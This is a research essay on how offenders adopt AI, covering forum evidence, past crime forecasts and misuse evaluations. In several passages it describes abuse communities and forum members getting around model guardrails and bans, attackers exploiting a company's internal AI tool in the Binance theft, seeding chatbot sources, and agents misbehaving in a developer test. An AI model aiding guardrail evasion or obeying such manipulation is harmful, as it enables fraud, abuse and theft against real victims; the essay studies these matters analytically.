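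Hughes and colleagues take the existence of a paid service as a sign that guardrails were working to some extent, since customers would not pay for pictures they could easily make themselves. They suggest tracking the price to measure how well guardrails hold. Early in 2026 Grok, the image generator built into the social network X, began to produce sexualised images of real people for ordinary users, without a specialist's help. This led to calls for a ban on the platform. By relaxing its restrictions, one company had sharply increased the number of people who could cause this harm.

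Offenders who make images of child sexual abuse have been more persistent. In a 2024 study of dark web posts cited by Hughes and colleagues, Davy and Lundrigan found that abuse communities were adapting image models to make these images and getting around the developers' restrictions. They were willing to do technical work without expecting to be paid, which we would not expect from the economics of booters and spam. Researchers cannot use posts or images to count these offenders. One offender can make thousands of images, so a hotline could record a huge increase while the number of offenders stayed the same.

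### Why forums and victims give different pictures

AI can write half of all spam even if most spammers don't use it. In an invented example, 990 small spammers send 1,000 emails a day each and ten large ones send 100,000 each. If only the large ones use AI, 1 per cent of spammers use it, but it writes just over 50 per cent of the spam. AI use would therefore look like early experimentation in a survey of spammers but like widespread adoption in a sample of inboxes.

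Forum members and victims also see different steps of the crime. Victims see the message, voice or video, which AI produces most easily, while forum members see the servers, accounts and payments behind it, where much less has changed. The two groups may be describing different offenders, because a company-sized scam operation can train its own staff and doesn't need to ask strangers for advice.

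Discussion of a method can also fall as its use grows. Hughes and colleagues found that threads about writing articles with AI peaked early and then declined steadily. They think this may show success, since people stop discussing a method once it works. Threads about criminal chatbots also declined, but there they concluded that the products were not much use. Both interpretations are plausible because the researchers had read the threads. A forecaster who had only the thread counts could not tell which decline might reflect success.

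The same problem weakens one of Hughes and colleagues' main arguments, which is that if AI had transformed hacking, people would be selling tools and guides for it on the forums, as they did with earlier innovations. This argument gives good reason to doubt a change that reached ordinary forum members, but less reason to doubt one confined to a few capable groups. They also acknowledge that some communities may have moved to Telegram or Discord.

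### How the timing compares

| Use of AI | Closest past case and its lag | Date that implies | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing spam | Email in advance-fee fraud, about 3 years | Late 2025 | 51% of spam by April 2025 |
| Writing business email compromise | The same | Late 2025 | 14% by April 2025 |
| Help with coding | Rented criminal tools, about 15 years | Late 2037 | Widespread on open forums from January 2026 |
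| Laundering | Cryptocurrency in organised crime, 5 to 17 years | 2027 to 2039 | Five mentions on Dread by January 2026 |
| Sexual images of real people | None | None | On sale by mid-2023 |

Offenders took up AI for spam somewhat earlier than estimated, and for coding much earlier. They had to build the market for rented tools themselves, whereas AI companies offered them a finished product that millions of other people were already using. Email was a better precedent for AI coding than rented tools were, although rented tools are closer to AI coding tools in what they do. Low price and easy access predicted the speed of adoption better than the tool's purpose did.

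The share of crime types is harder to score. There is some evidence for six: spam, romance scams, business email compromise, ransomware, denial-of-service attacks and laundering. By late 2025 AI was in routine use for spam, probably for romance scams, and arguably for business email compromise, depending on whether 14 per cent counts as routine use. That is one to three of the six, or 17 to 50 per cent, close to the predicted 15 to 43. But adding the sale of sexual images would raise the range to 29 to 57 per cent. A lack of evidence about ransomware gangs also doesn't prove that they weren't using AI.

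All these lags are counted from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which is too late for some uses. Forum members were discussing cloned voices before then, so this start date makes the uptake of voice cloning look faster than it was. The date may be too early for coding. If the relevant technology is the Claude models that forum members took up in early 2026, they adopted it at about the same time as professional programmers, and the lag was close to zero.

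## Scoring earlier forecasts of technology and crime

Anyone who compares past uptake lags with offenders' use of AI has the benefit of hindsight, which people who published forecasts did not have. Four sets of forecasts are old enough or specific enough to score at least in part: one by a British government panel in 2000, one by an international group in 2018, a ranking of AI crimes from a 2019 workshop, and one by a British security agency in 2024 and 2025.

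Most of these forecasters used some form of horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change and their possible consequences. In *How to police the future*, Ekblom (2005) tried to make such searches more rigorous for crime risks from science and technology. Horizon scanners usually consult experts in a workshop or through a Delphi exercise, in which experts answer questions separately, read a summary of one another's answers and revise their own. A Delphi panel contributed to the Home Office's *The future of netcrime now* (2004). According to the Department of Justice Canada review, expert methods are most useful for predicting the kinds of crime that will appear. The review uses statistics to predict the amount.

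Warnings are hard to score because the people who issue them hope to be wrong. Grundy and colleagues wrote that the best outcome is a prediction that fails because somebody acted on it. Forecasters could use this argument to excuse almost any mistake, so scorers should accept it only when someone can identify the action that prevented the crime.

### A government panel looks ahead to 2020

The British government set up its Foresight Crime Prevention Panel in April 1999 to consider how science, technology and society might affect crime over the next 20 years, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 2002). Five task forces, with members from business, universities, charities, the police and government, predicted in the panel's *Turning the Corner* (2000) that technology would let individuals commit more far-reaching crimes, that crime would become global faster than the police could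 prepare for, and that electronic crime would keep growing. They also thought property crime might fall while violent crime rose, partly because goods and buildings that worked only for authorised users could cause social unrest.

Property crime did fall, but the panel deserves little credit for predicting this because crime was already falling. The national crime survey found that just under 27 per cent of adults were victims of crime in 2000, down from 39 per cent in 1995. The Independent's *Big drop in crime is a sign of shift in society* reported that this was the third fall in a row. The prediction about violence was wrong, since the same survey showed violence falling over the next two decades. Electronic crime grew enormously, but the panel did not say by how much it would grow, so even a small increase would have proved the prediction right.

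An earlier paper from the panel was more specific. In one of its scenarios, retold in The Independent's *Britain 2020?*, cash has disappeared by 2009 and cars drive themselves on main roads. A robber with a knife uses a "credit siphon" to move money from the victim's smart card to an anonymous one, and sprays cheap scent to confuse police odour detectors. Almost none of this had happened by 2020. A Foresight report summarised in LinuxSecurity's *The year is 2020 and it's a digicrime nightmare scenario* was more accurate in its broader prediction that thieves would want a person's digital identity instead of their car stereo. The forecasters correctly identified what would become worth stealing, but the credit siphon scenario still assumed that the thief would rob the victim in person.

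### The 2018 report on malicious AI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) developed its forecasts from a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors considered technologies that existed or were plausible within five years. They reasoned from AI's general properties: it can do some tasks more cheaply than people, it is easy to copy, and it lets attackers keep their distance from victims. They concluded that AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones and make attacks more precisely targeted.

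The forecasters gave one sign that others could check, a rise in spear phishing (messages tailored to a particular person) relative to other phishing. Nobody seems to have measured spear phishing's share consistently. But the prediction was early at best, because the five years it covered ended around February 2023, when ChatGPT was three months old, and AI then spread faster in bulk spam than in business email compromise.

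The group correctly predicted that criminals would imitate people's voices. It also expected criminals to automate service tasks such as processing payments and talking to ransomware victims. Forum members began using AI agents for dull administrative work in 2026, about three years after the period the group considered.

The group's scenarios were much more dramatic. In one, organised criminals use AI to find dozens of new software flaws, infect hundreds of millions of devices and make tens of millions of people pay €300 each. Even ten million victims would have paid €3 billion, roughly three times the record amount that ransomware gangs collected in 2023. Brundage and colleagues said their scenarios were not definitive forecasts, so it would be unfair to mark this one wrong, though readers may remember the scenario better than the disclaimer.

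Brundage and colleagues cite a survey in which 62 per cent of people at a security conference expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. Even with a deadline, this forecast is almost impossible to score because, as they point out, investigators often can't tell whether AI, a person or a simple program carried out an attack.

The forecasters' best prediction was based on past technologies. They expected malicious use of AI to grow alongside its use in society, as malicious use of electricity, software and computer networks had, because a general-purpose technology eventually becomes easier to use than to avoid. Consistent with this prediction, forum members took up AI coding in early 2026, at about the same time as professional programmers.

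### A workshop ranks AI crimes

In February 2019, University College London's Dawes Centre for Future Crime helped organise a two-day workshop for 31 people, of whom 14 came from universities, ten from the public sector and seven from companies. The participants considered threats up to 15 years ahead. The organisers counted 18 categories of crime in the results, although their published descriptions cover 20.

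Small groups rated each crime for harm, criminal profit, achievability and difficulty of defeat. They placed sticky notes on a grid with room for only a few crimes at each extreme, which made them choose the crimes that really stood out. The organisers averaged the groups' ratings, put them on a common scale and combined them:

severity = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit)

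Suppose a crime scores 1 for achievability, 0.5 for difficulty of defeat, 2 for harm and 1 for profit. The first two scores add up to 1.5 and the last two to 3, so the crime's severity is the smaller sum, 1.5. Using the smaller sum keeps a very harmful but almost impossible crime from topping the list.

The delegates ranked impersonation by fake audio or video first, and criminals have since used it in several kinds of fraud. They also ranked the use of driverless vehicles as weapons among the six most serious threats, but there seems to be no documented attack of this kind. The forecast period runs until 2034, so the delegates could still be right. They already knew that an attacker would have to override the vehicle's safety systems, and that ordinary barriers would stop the vehicle. An attacker who can hire and drive a van has little reason to do the extra work.

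Forgery, meaning AI-made art or music sold under a false claim of authorship, came last. The organisers' explanation focuses on physical paintings that would have to fool a gallery or auction house. Forum members found an easier version in AI-written ebooks, which count as forgery if buyers think a person wrote them. Each sale earns little, so the delegates may have been right about the harm even though they underestimated how readily people would do it.

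A more serious omission was the lack of a separate category for sexual images of real people. The delegates rated AI-assisted stalking and abuse in relationships low for harm because they thought such crimes target one person at a time and can't be committed at scale. The AI-made nude pictures on sale by mid-2023 also targeted individuals, but AI had made the crime easy to repeat.

The organisers acknowledged that current events influenced the rankings. During the workshop, news broke of an AI text generator that its creators thought might be too dangerous to release, and the organisers cited the story in their account to support a high achievability rating for AI-written fake news.

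### The security agency's assessments

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives the most precise forecasts of the four. Its analysts combine classified intelligence with public research and information from industry, and they use terms that stand for fixed ranges of probability. "Unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 per cent, "highly likely" 80 to 90 per cent, and "almost certain" at least 95 per cent. The NCSC's January 2024 report, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, covers the following two years.

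The analysts expected AI to help attackers mainly with deceiving people, and to improve existing methods rather than create new ones. Both predictions fit what researchers later found in inboxes and on forums. The analysts thought advanced uses were unlikely before 2025 and would probably be limited to well-resourced attackers. The best-known advanced case, the Chinese state espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025, fits this forecast.

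The forecasts were less accurate about criminal services. The NCSC considered it almost certain that capable groups would sell AI tools, making "improved capability available to anyone willing to pay". People did sell such tools, but few buyers seem to have gained much from them.

The assessment's forecasts for malware contradict each other. Its table lists a moderate uplift in making tools for novices and only a minimal one for organised criminals, but the forecast in the text is that any limited uplift will go to attackers who are already capable. Experienced programmers did benefit most on the forums, so the text was more accurate than the table.

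The headline prediction, that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks, is too vague to score. The analysts gave no starting figure and no way to separate AI from other causes. They also said that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI. By that test, a rise caused by cheaper phishing kits or a new ransomware gang would also confirm the prediction.

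The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, said that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. The AI-run ransomware attack of July 2026 puts this forecast in doubt, but whether the attack contradicts it depends on the meaning of "advanced", which the NCSC doesn't define.

Even a clear case would not prove the analysts wrong, because something with a 30 per cent chance should happen three times in ten. The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score:

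score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. If the event happens in three of ten such forecasts, the average score is 0.21. Somebody who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25. The difference is so small that it would take many forecasts to show whether the analysts' probabilities were any good.

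### The pattern of errors

| Year | Prediction | Mark | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Property crime falls | Right | The fall had already begun |
| 2000 | Violent crime rises | Wrong | Direction |
| 2000 | Electronic crime grows | Right | No amount |
| 2018 | Phishing becomes more targeted | Early at best | Timing, and who adopts first |
| 2018 | Criminals imitate voices | Right | No amount |
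| 2018 | Criminals automate service tasks | Early | Timing |
| 2019 | Driverless vehicles are a top threat | Not so far | Ignores easier methods |
| 2019 | Forgery is the least serious threat | Spread anyway | Overlooks cheap versions |
| 2024 | AI helps mainly with deceiving people | Right | Size of the effect unknown |
| 2024 | Criminals sell AI tools that improve buyers' abilities | Early at best | Sales without much benefit |
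| 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of attacks | Too vague | No baseline |
| 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 | Open | "Advanced" undefined |

Forecasters were best at identifying the kind of crime, especially when offenders were already committing it by other means. They were worse at predicting timing, and they said so little about scale that it is hard to show they were wrong. Scoring a different set of predictions would change the results, but that set would probably also contain few numbers.

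The worst misjudgements about the kind of crime arose because none of the workshop's four ratings measured whether AI would work better than the offender's existing method. Rogers called this relative advantage and thought it important to adoption. Without that comparison, an elaborate attack with a driverless car can rank above a tedious scheme that people will actually carry out.

No independent study seems to have scored a large set of past crime forecasts. The closest is a review of Project 2020, a set of scenarios from 2012 about the future of cybercrime. The project's participants found that 84 per cent of the cybercrimes they had anticipated appeared, according to M3AAWG's *Uncertainty is no excuse for failing to prepare*. Victoria Baines, who worked on the project, said in SC Magazine's *From a tech explosion to accidental cyberattacks, researchers offer a glimpse* (2021) that most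 of the threats were present "in some form, at least" by 2020.

A single case would meet that standard. Dark Reading's *Automation & Pervasive, Connected Technology to Pose Cyber Threats in 2030* reports that the review found only nine of the project's 19 technology predictions had become mainstream by 2020. The participants were assessing their own predictions while launching a sequel, and a hit rate leaves out the crimes they failed to anticipate. ICSPA, the industry alliance behind the project, had said that its scenarios were "not predictions of a single future".

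Scenarios are still useful for planning. Masseh Tahiry, a security adviser quoted in The OSPAs' *Horizon scanning* (2022), works with eight at a time because people who have three tend to settle on the middle one. But with eight scenarios, there is a good chance that part of one will come true, so planners who use many should also state how likely each one is.

### Whether past cases helped

Grundy and colleagues relied on past cases most openly, using the way offenders had exploited earlier innovations to predict crime harvests from the euro, the Year 2000 computer bug and digital television. They expected saboteurs to exploit the bug because people would blame it for any breakdown, but the date passed without serious failures that could have concealed sabotage. They expected burglars to look for the distinctive aerials of homes with digital television. Ekblom's examples from three years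 later include a maths student who cracked a satellite broadcaster's security code and spread the method online, which is theft of the signal and doesn't require burglary. Grundy and colleagues predicted a harvest from the euro "unless very carefully managed", which makes the prediction almost impossible to refute.

The forecasters therefore could not reliably tell from past cases which innovation offenders would exploit, or how. The Fraud Advisory Panel's *Fraud Futures* (2018) gives a timeline of when each type of cybercrime first became apparent. It puts the first illegal interception of telecommunications 30 years after the technology appeared in 1837. But the first known case of a crime is a poor guide to when it becomes routine, and none of the four sets of forecasts used a collection of past lags to set a date. Nobody has yet tested in advance whether doing so improves a forecast.

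In the available cases, the 2018 group expected several criminal uses of AI too early, while forecasts based on past lags put AI coding and some uses of Bitcoin too late. If that pattern holds, combining the two kinds of forecast, as Kahneman and Tversky's formula does, would work better than relying on either alone. However, a few cases scored with hindsight aren't enough to determine how much weight each should get.

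## Adjusting for the ways AI differs from earlier technologies

Forecasting from the past cases puts criminals' uptake of AI coding much too late, probably because AI differs from earlier technologies. Eight differences seem large enough to change an estimate. Some affect the uptake lag, and others affect the ceiling on uptake or the harm each user does.

| Difference | Effect on the estimate | Evidence | Closest past case |
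|---|---|---|---|
| Over a billion people already use AI | Shorter lag | Strong for writing and coding | Email |
| Capability keeps rising after adoption | Shorter lag, higher ceiling | Moderate | 3D-printed guns |
| Agents can replace labour | Higher ceiling, more harm per offender | Growing, but mostly from press and company reports | CAPTCHA solving |
| Open-weight models follow within months and nobody can withdraw them | Shortens any delay that developers impose | Good on the delay, thin on criminal use | The leaked Zeus code |
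| Developers can refuse, monitor and ban users | Longer lag, mainly for novices | Moderate | Authentication of mobile phones |
| Offenders lack capital and trust | Longer lag, lower ceiling | Strong for small-scale offenders, irrelevant to states | Rented criminal tools |
| Defenders use the same systems | Probably a lower ceiling | Weak, mostly companies' own claims | Safes |
| Markets saturate | Less profit per user, but sometimes more use | Moderate | Spam |

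### Reasons to expect faster uptake

OpenAI alone had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Many offenders will have learned to use a chatbot for work or school before they think of using it for fraud. This is a good reason to expect short lags in criminal adoption for tasks that lawful users also do, such as writing messages and code, but not for laundering, which very few chatbot users practise.

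AI also improves after people adopt it. A cloned phone did the same job until the phone company cut it off, whereas an AI subscriber may get a better model every few months without doing anything. Offenders who tried an early version and gave up may come back, as they did with printed guns once the designs improved. Forum members' turn to AI coding in early 2026, when improved Claude models were spreading, fits this pattern. But frequent updates also have a drawback for offenders. Hughes and colleagues note that advice on how to prompt a model goes out of date quickly.

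Earlier tools mostly automated one narrow task, and people did the rest. AI agents can do a sequence of tasks, which could ease the shortage of people willing to do dull work. The best count of attacks carried out by agents comes from *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of 289 reported cyberattacks in which the attackers are known or credibly suspected to have used AI.

| Year | Reported attacks involving AI | AI did some of the attack itself | Share |
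|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

In the other cases AI only assisted a person. AI ran the attack on its own in 25 of the 289 cases, and only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers. The database counts published reports, and journalists and security companies have more reason to publish a case in which AI did the hacking than one in which it edited an email. It includes only attacks that involve AI, so the 45 per cent does not measure agents' share of all hacking. Still, a rise from none to 79 in two years is too large for selective reporting alone to explain.

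Individual reports describe larger teams of agents. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers one example, a campaign that the security company TrendAI analysed. Ordinary forum members have used agents for simpler jobs, such as running bots. Offenders who no longer have to pay staff for this work may have to buy phones instead, because technology companies block accounts that seem to share a device. Since January 2026, members have therefore increasingly discussed phone farms, which are collections of real phones that make bots look like separate people.

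Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long a developer can keep a capability from offenders. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average, and in late 2026 the best open-weight models were still some months behind. Open-weight developers can't monitor how people use downloaded copies or take them back. The closest precedent is the 2011 leak of the Zeus malware, after which its developers lost control of it and other criminals built a rental business on it.

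The lag is probably longer for a typical offender, because the best open-weight models need far more computing power than a home computer has. Hughes and colleagues used a small open-weight model on their own equipment to find threads about AI coding, and it almost always misclassified those threads. They acknowledge that more training or better instructions might have helped. For crimes that need an unrestricted model, a forecaster should measure the time to adoption from when a good enough model can run on equipment that offenders can afford to buy or rent.

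### Reasons to expect slower uptake

Past defenders rarely had as much control as AI developers, who can see each request and refuse it. Phone companies came closest when they began to authenticate every phone before connecting a call. Forum members' complaints suggest that refusals have slowed novices down. Hughes and colleagues think guardrails help even when people can get around them, because the extra effort makes it harder to operate at scale. Guardrails vary between companies, though, and many forum members reported that those of the Chinese model DeepSeek were weaker than those of American models.

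In April 2026 Anthropic used a stronger control and withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. Citing a leap in hacking ability, it gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

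The public therefore waited about two months for a guarded version, and will probably wait longer for an unguarded one. If other developers kept to the earlier trend and open-weight models stayed three months behind, an open model that could exploit flaws equally well would arrive about ten months after Mythos Preview, in early 2027. A ten-month delay makes little difference to a crime with a five-year uptake lag, but it matters much more for a use like coding, which offenders took up almost as soon as good models existed. The delay also gives defenders time to fix the flaws that the model can exploit.

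Banned users can try to buy another account. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in AI accounts, along with requests for help evading bans. But buyers on criminal forums have always had trouble knowing whom to trust, and since January 2026 forum members have complained of more scams, many of them involving fake access to Claude.

Lack of money is another obstacle. Lawful start-ups find it expensive to adapt AI to their own work, according to research that Hughes and colleagues cite, and criminal groups have the same costs without investors to cover them. One forum member expected that an AI tool running unsupervised would use up all their credit in a day. This obstacle may matter less as prices fall, and it has never applied to states. EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026) cites Chainalysis data in which North Korean hackers account for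 89 per cent of reported losses from cryptocurrency hacks in 2026. Forecasting those losses therefore mostly means forecasting one government's behaviour, and evidence about small-time criminals is of little use for that.

Defenders have the same technology, and often more money to spend on it. Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, is one of the few companies to publish figures, and said that more than 100 AI models support its fraud controls. According to The Block's *Binance says AI security systems prevented $10.5 billion in user losses* (2026), the company claimed to have protected $1.98 billion from 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts in the first quarter of 2026. That is about $86 per attempt, but nobody can check how many would have succeeded. Binance's researchers had estimated that AI was twice as good at exploitation as at detection. If that is right, giving both sides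 the same tools would favour offenders, at least at first. One reason is that many filters look for repeated text, and AI makes it easy to word every message differently.

Saturation, the last stage in Anderson and colleagues' framework, can increase the use of AI. Hughes and colleagues describe forum members who earn advertising money from websites full of cheap articles. From 2024, these members complained that their income was falling, partly because Google had begun to answer searches with AI summaries. They used AI to produce even more pages to try to make up for the lower income from each one, but reported mixed results. The use of AI can spread in such a market even if few people gain from it, so saturation is better treated as a limit on profit than on use.

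### AI as a target

All eight differences concern AI that offenders choose to use. They can also exploit AI that their victims have installed, and the best-documented example is the theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance on 29 October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, sets out the steps in the company's incident report:

1. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a compromised programming tool that he had found through a search engine. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with.
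2. In September, somebody posing as a project director at a non-existent company contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, the engineer was asked to download a coding test that contained malware.
3. On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of systems that two wallet developers used.
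4. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious program against the service that approves payments from the wallets. Within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency, and they then moved on to others.

Binance said the attackers used the AI tool to reach a "container deployment token", according to The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026). This is a digital pass for installing software on a company's systems. By 3 November, companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen money. The FBI blames a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor, but North Korea denies this.

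People disagree about how much AI mattered in the Binance theft. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that only the victim's AI was new. Segal thinks the attackers could have carried out every other step without a model, since fake recruiters, infected files and stolen passwords are all old methods. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, agrees that there is no evidence that AI agents carried out the theft, but thinks its speed and the spread of the money over thousands of wallets suggest that the thieves used AI to improve their methods. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, likewise describes thousands of seemingly automated transactions. Researchers quoted by EconoTimes think AI may be helping North Korean hackers choose which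 companies to attack.

Speed is weak evidence that attackers used AI, because an ordinary program can empty a wallet in seconds and launderers automated transfers long before ChatGPT. Segal's argument is also inconclusive, because attackers who could have managed without a model may still have used one, for example to write the recruiter's messages. Some commentators also have something to gain. Segal's company sells a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls. *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026) reports a talk in which Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI was aiding attackers, an explanation that makes the victims of hacking look less careless. The public evidence shows that the attackers in this theft exploited a company's AI, but not whether they also used their own.

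When offenders exploit AI that their victims have adopted, the most useful diffusion curve for a forecaster is the one for companies that let AI tools reach sensitive systems. The Binance thieves didn't need to buy an AI tool, get around its guardrails or pay for computing power, because their victim had already adopted one. The hustlers at the Manhattan bus terminal similarly made calls through private companies' telephone exchanges.

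Ordinary offenders have barely started to attack AI systems. Hughes and colleagues found no practical discussion of attacks on companies' AI tools, apart from minor talk of websites that AI had coded badly. But forum members were trying to influence public chatbots by posting on sites that chatbots draw on, such as Reddit, so that the chatbots would recommend their products. One claimed to own more than 30 per cent of the sources that a chatbot used to answer questions about a particular niche, but had gained no visitors from it. Hughes and colleagues expect new criminal markets to appear if businesses succeed in using AI agents. If they are right, lawful uptake of agents would give early warning of those markets.

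### How far to move the estimate

Adjusting for each difference separately and adding up the results would be a mistake, because several differences overlap and the choice of reference class already accounts for some of them. For example, a forecaster who starts from the five-year median for cheap, open technologies and then subtracts time because AI is cheap and popular counts the same advantage twice. The main differences that the past cases don't already reflect are agents, continuing improvement and developers' control over their models.

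A forecaster can use Kahneman and Tversky's formula to combine these differences with the past cases. Suppose the forecaster wants to know when AI agents will routinely run ransomware attacks, counting from January 2026. The forecaster estimates five years from the reference class, but thinks the differences will cut this to two. With a ρ of 0.3, the combined estimate is 5 + 0.3 × (2 − 5), or 4.1 years, in early 2030. With a ρ of 0.8, it is 2.6 years, in the summer of 2028.

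Much of the disagreement about AI and crime is in effect about ρ. People who expect continuity stay close to the average because they think reasoning from AI's special features has a poor record, while those who expect a break think these features are so unusual that the average hardly applies. The forecasts that can be scored so far give some support to both views.

### Continuity or a break with the past

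Hughes and colleagues describe two hypothetical futures, representing the least and the most change they think plausible. In the first, called Vibercrime, offenders use AI piecemeal for coding and basic administration. Skilled people become somewhat more productive but spend part of the time they save checking the results. Beginners produce a glut of poor, insecure tools that they don't understand. The main criminal businesses stay much the same.

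The upper one is the Stand-Alone Complex, named after a Japanese science-fiction series. In it, someone packages a whole criminal business as a set of AI agents, a "crime-gang-in-a-box", and sells it to people who want an income for little work. This would be as large a change as the rise of cybercrime-as-a-service. Hughes and colleagues don't expect it to remove human labour entirely, because improvised tools break down and police, technology companies and rival criminals keep interfering. They also expect the operators to fight over infected computers, servers and customers.

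The researchers conclude that offenders are mostly fitting AI into existing kinds of crime, with some signs of the upper scenario among people who run large numbers of bots. They advise governments and industry "don't panic". But the scenarios overlap, since even Vibercrime assumes that a criminal business will eventually need far fewer staff. The scenarios are also limits for the cybercrime underground, so a state or a professional gang could go beyond them without leaving any trace on the forums that the researchers read. The data end in July 2026, before the events that have most persuaded people that a break has begun.

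Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known advocates of the view that AI's effects depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. They argue for it with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), while accepting that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. The three also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones.

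This view needs adjusting for offenders, who have no regulators or compliance departments to satisfy. They do still depend on banks, exchanges or launderers to move stolen money. The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks may be more useful for forecasting crime. An AI agent can tell whether it has broken into a computer, so it can keep trying until it succeeds. It has much more difficulty telling whether a launderer is honest or a victim is about to call the police. If this gap persists, AI should change how offenders break into computers sooner than it changes how they get paid.

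The argument that criminals will adopt AI differently from earlier technologies rests largely on a wave of attacks in the autumn of 2026 that security experts call Black October. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports experts' view that hackers are becoming "AI agent babysitters" who supervise models as they attack websites. *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (The News International, 2026) reports that companies that help hacked businesses are turning new victims away. One of them, the Israeli firm Sygnia, reached full capacity on 29 October. If these accounts are right, agents have removed a limit that applied to every earlier tool, the number of skilled people available to use it.

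*Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that research released around the Black Hat security conference in August found AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing the methods defenders already faced. The October wave is also a mixed group of events. *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'* (Lake, 2026) includes both a decade-old flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and AI agents that acted in unintended ways. An agent misbehaving in its developer's own test is a safety problem rather than criminal uptake.

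Even if offenders use AI only for old methods, its effects could depart from the pattern of earlier technologies, because a gang that attacks ten times as many companies in the usual way could do ten times the harm. It matters more whether AI agents can also handle the steps after the break-in. The News International reports that the October wave left even ransomware gangs overloaded. That would be consistent with the bottleneck having moved from breaking in to handling victims, much as email moved the bottleneck in advance-fee fraud from postage to writing replies.

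Each position predicts something that the others don't, or at least not so soon.

| Position | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Vibercrime | Many small sellers of poor AI-made tools, with little change in victims' losses | A product that runs a whole crime and keeps paying customers for a year |
| Stand-Alone Complex | Strangers buying such a product, making money and renewing | Agents on forums still doing mainly administrative work at the end of 2028 |
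| Institutions set the pace | Criminal use of agents rising in step with companies' use; losses falling when banks or exchanges change their procedures | Losses jumping within weeks of a model's release, before most companies have adopted it |
| Agents break the pattern | Gangs collecting from many more victims without hiring more negotiators or launderers | Many more break-ins but no more ransoms paid |

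The ransoms paid for attacks in October and November 2026 will be an early test of the last row. Victims can take weeks to pay and analysts take longer to identify the payment addresses, so the first totals will probably be too low.

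## Using uptake estimates in misuse evaluations

A misuse evaluation tests how much an AI model could help someone cause deliberate harm. Developers and governments run these tests because they have to decide whether to release or restrict a model before there are any figures on crimes involving it. The results don't show how many offenders will use the model or how much crime will follow.

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) makes this argument about hacking. Risk assessors normally identify a hazard, then estimate how often it will occur and how bad the consequences will be. A high score on a hacking test identifies a hazard but is only part of what assessors need to estimate how often it will occur. That also depends on whether offenders think the tool is worth adopting, for example because it cuts their costs, reaches more victims, needs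 little expertise or gets past defences.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's cautionary example is a technique that makes image-recognition software misread a picture by making tiny changes to it. A landmark 2013 paper on the technique has more than 18,000 citations, but they knew of no documented case of anyone using it to cause harm outside research, and people who wanted to fool a camera wore a mask instead.

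In early 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda thought that offenders were making little use of AI-written phishing emails. That was probably already wrong, since Barracuda found that AI was writing half of all spam by April. Their explanation for why phishing had not surged has held up better. They suspected that writing emails was not what limited phishing, because the number of attacks had dropped sharply when a provider of free web addresses shut down. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most trusting people reply. If Herley is right, a test that rewards convincing emails measures the wrong skill.

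### Testing the model alone

Most evaluations are capability benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that a model attempts by itself. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to base one on real attacks. They examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven common types of attack, such as phishing and denial of service. They used records of past breaches and a survey of experts to find the phases that required the most time, money or skill from attackers, then selected 50 challenges to test those phases. In each challenge, the model had to find a hidden piece of text in a practice computer system using no more than 30 commands.

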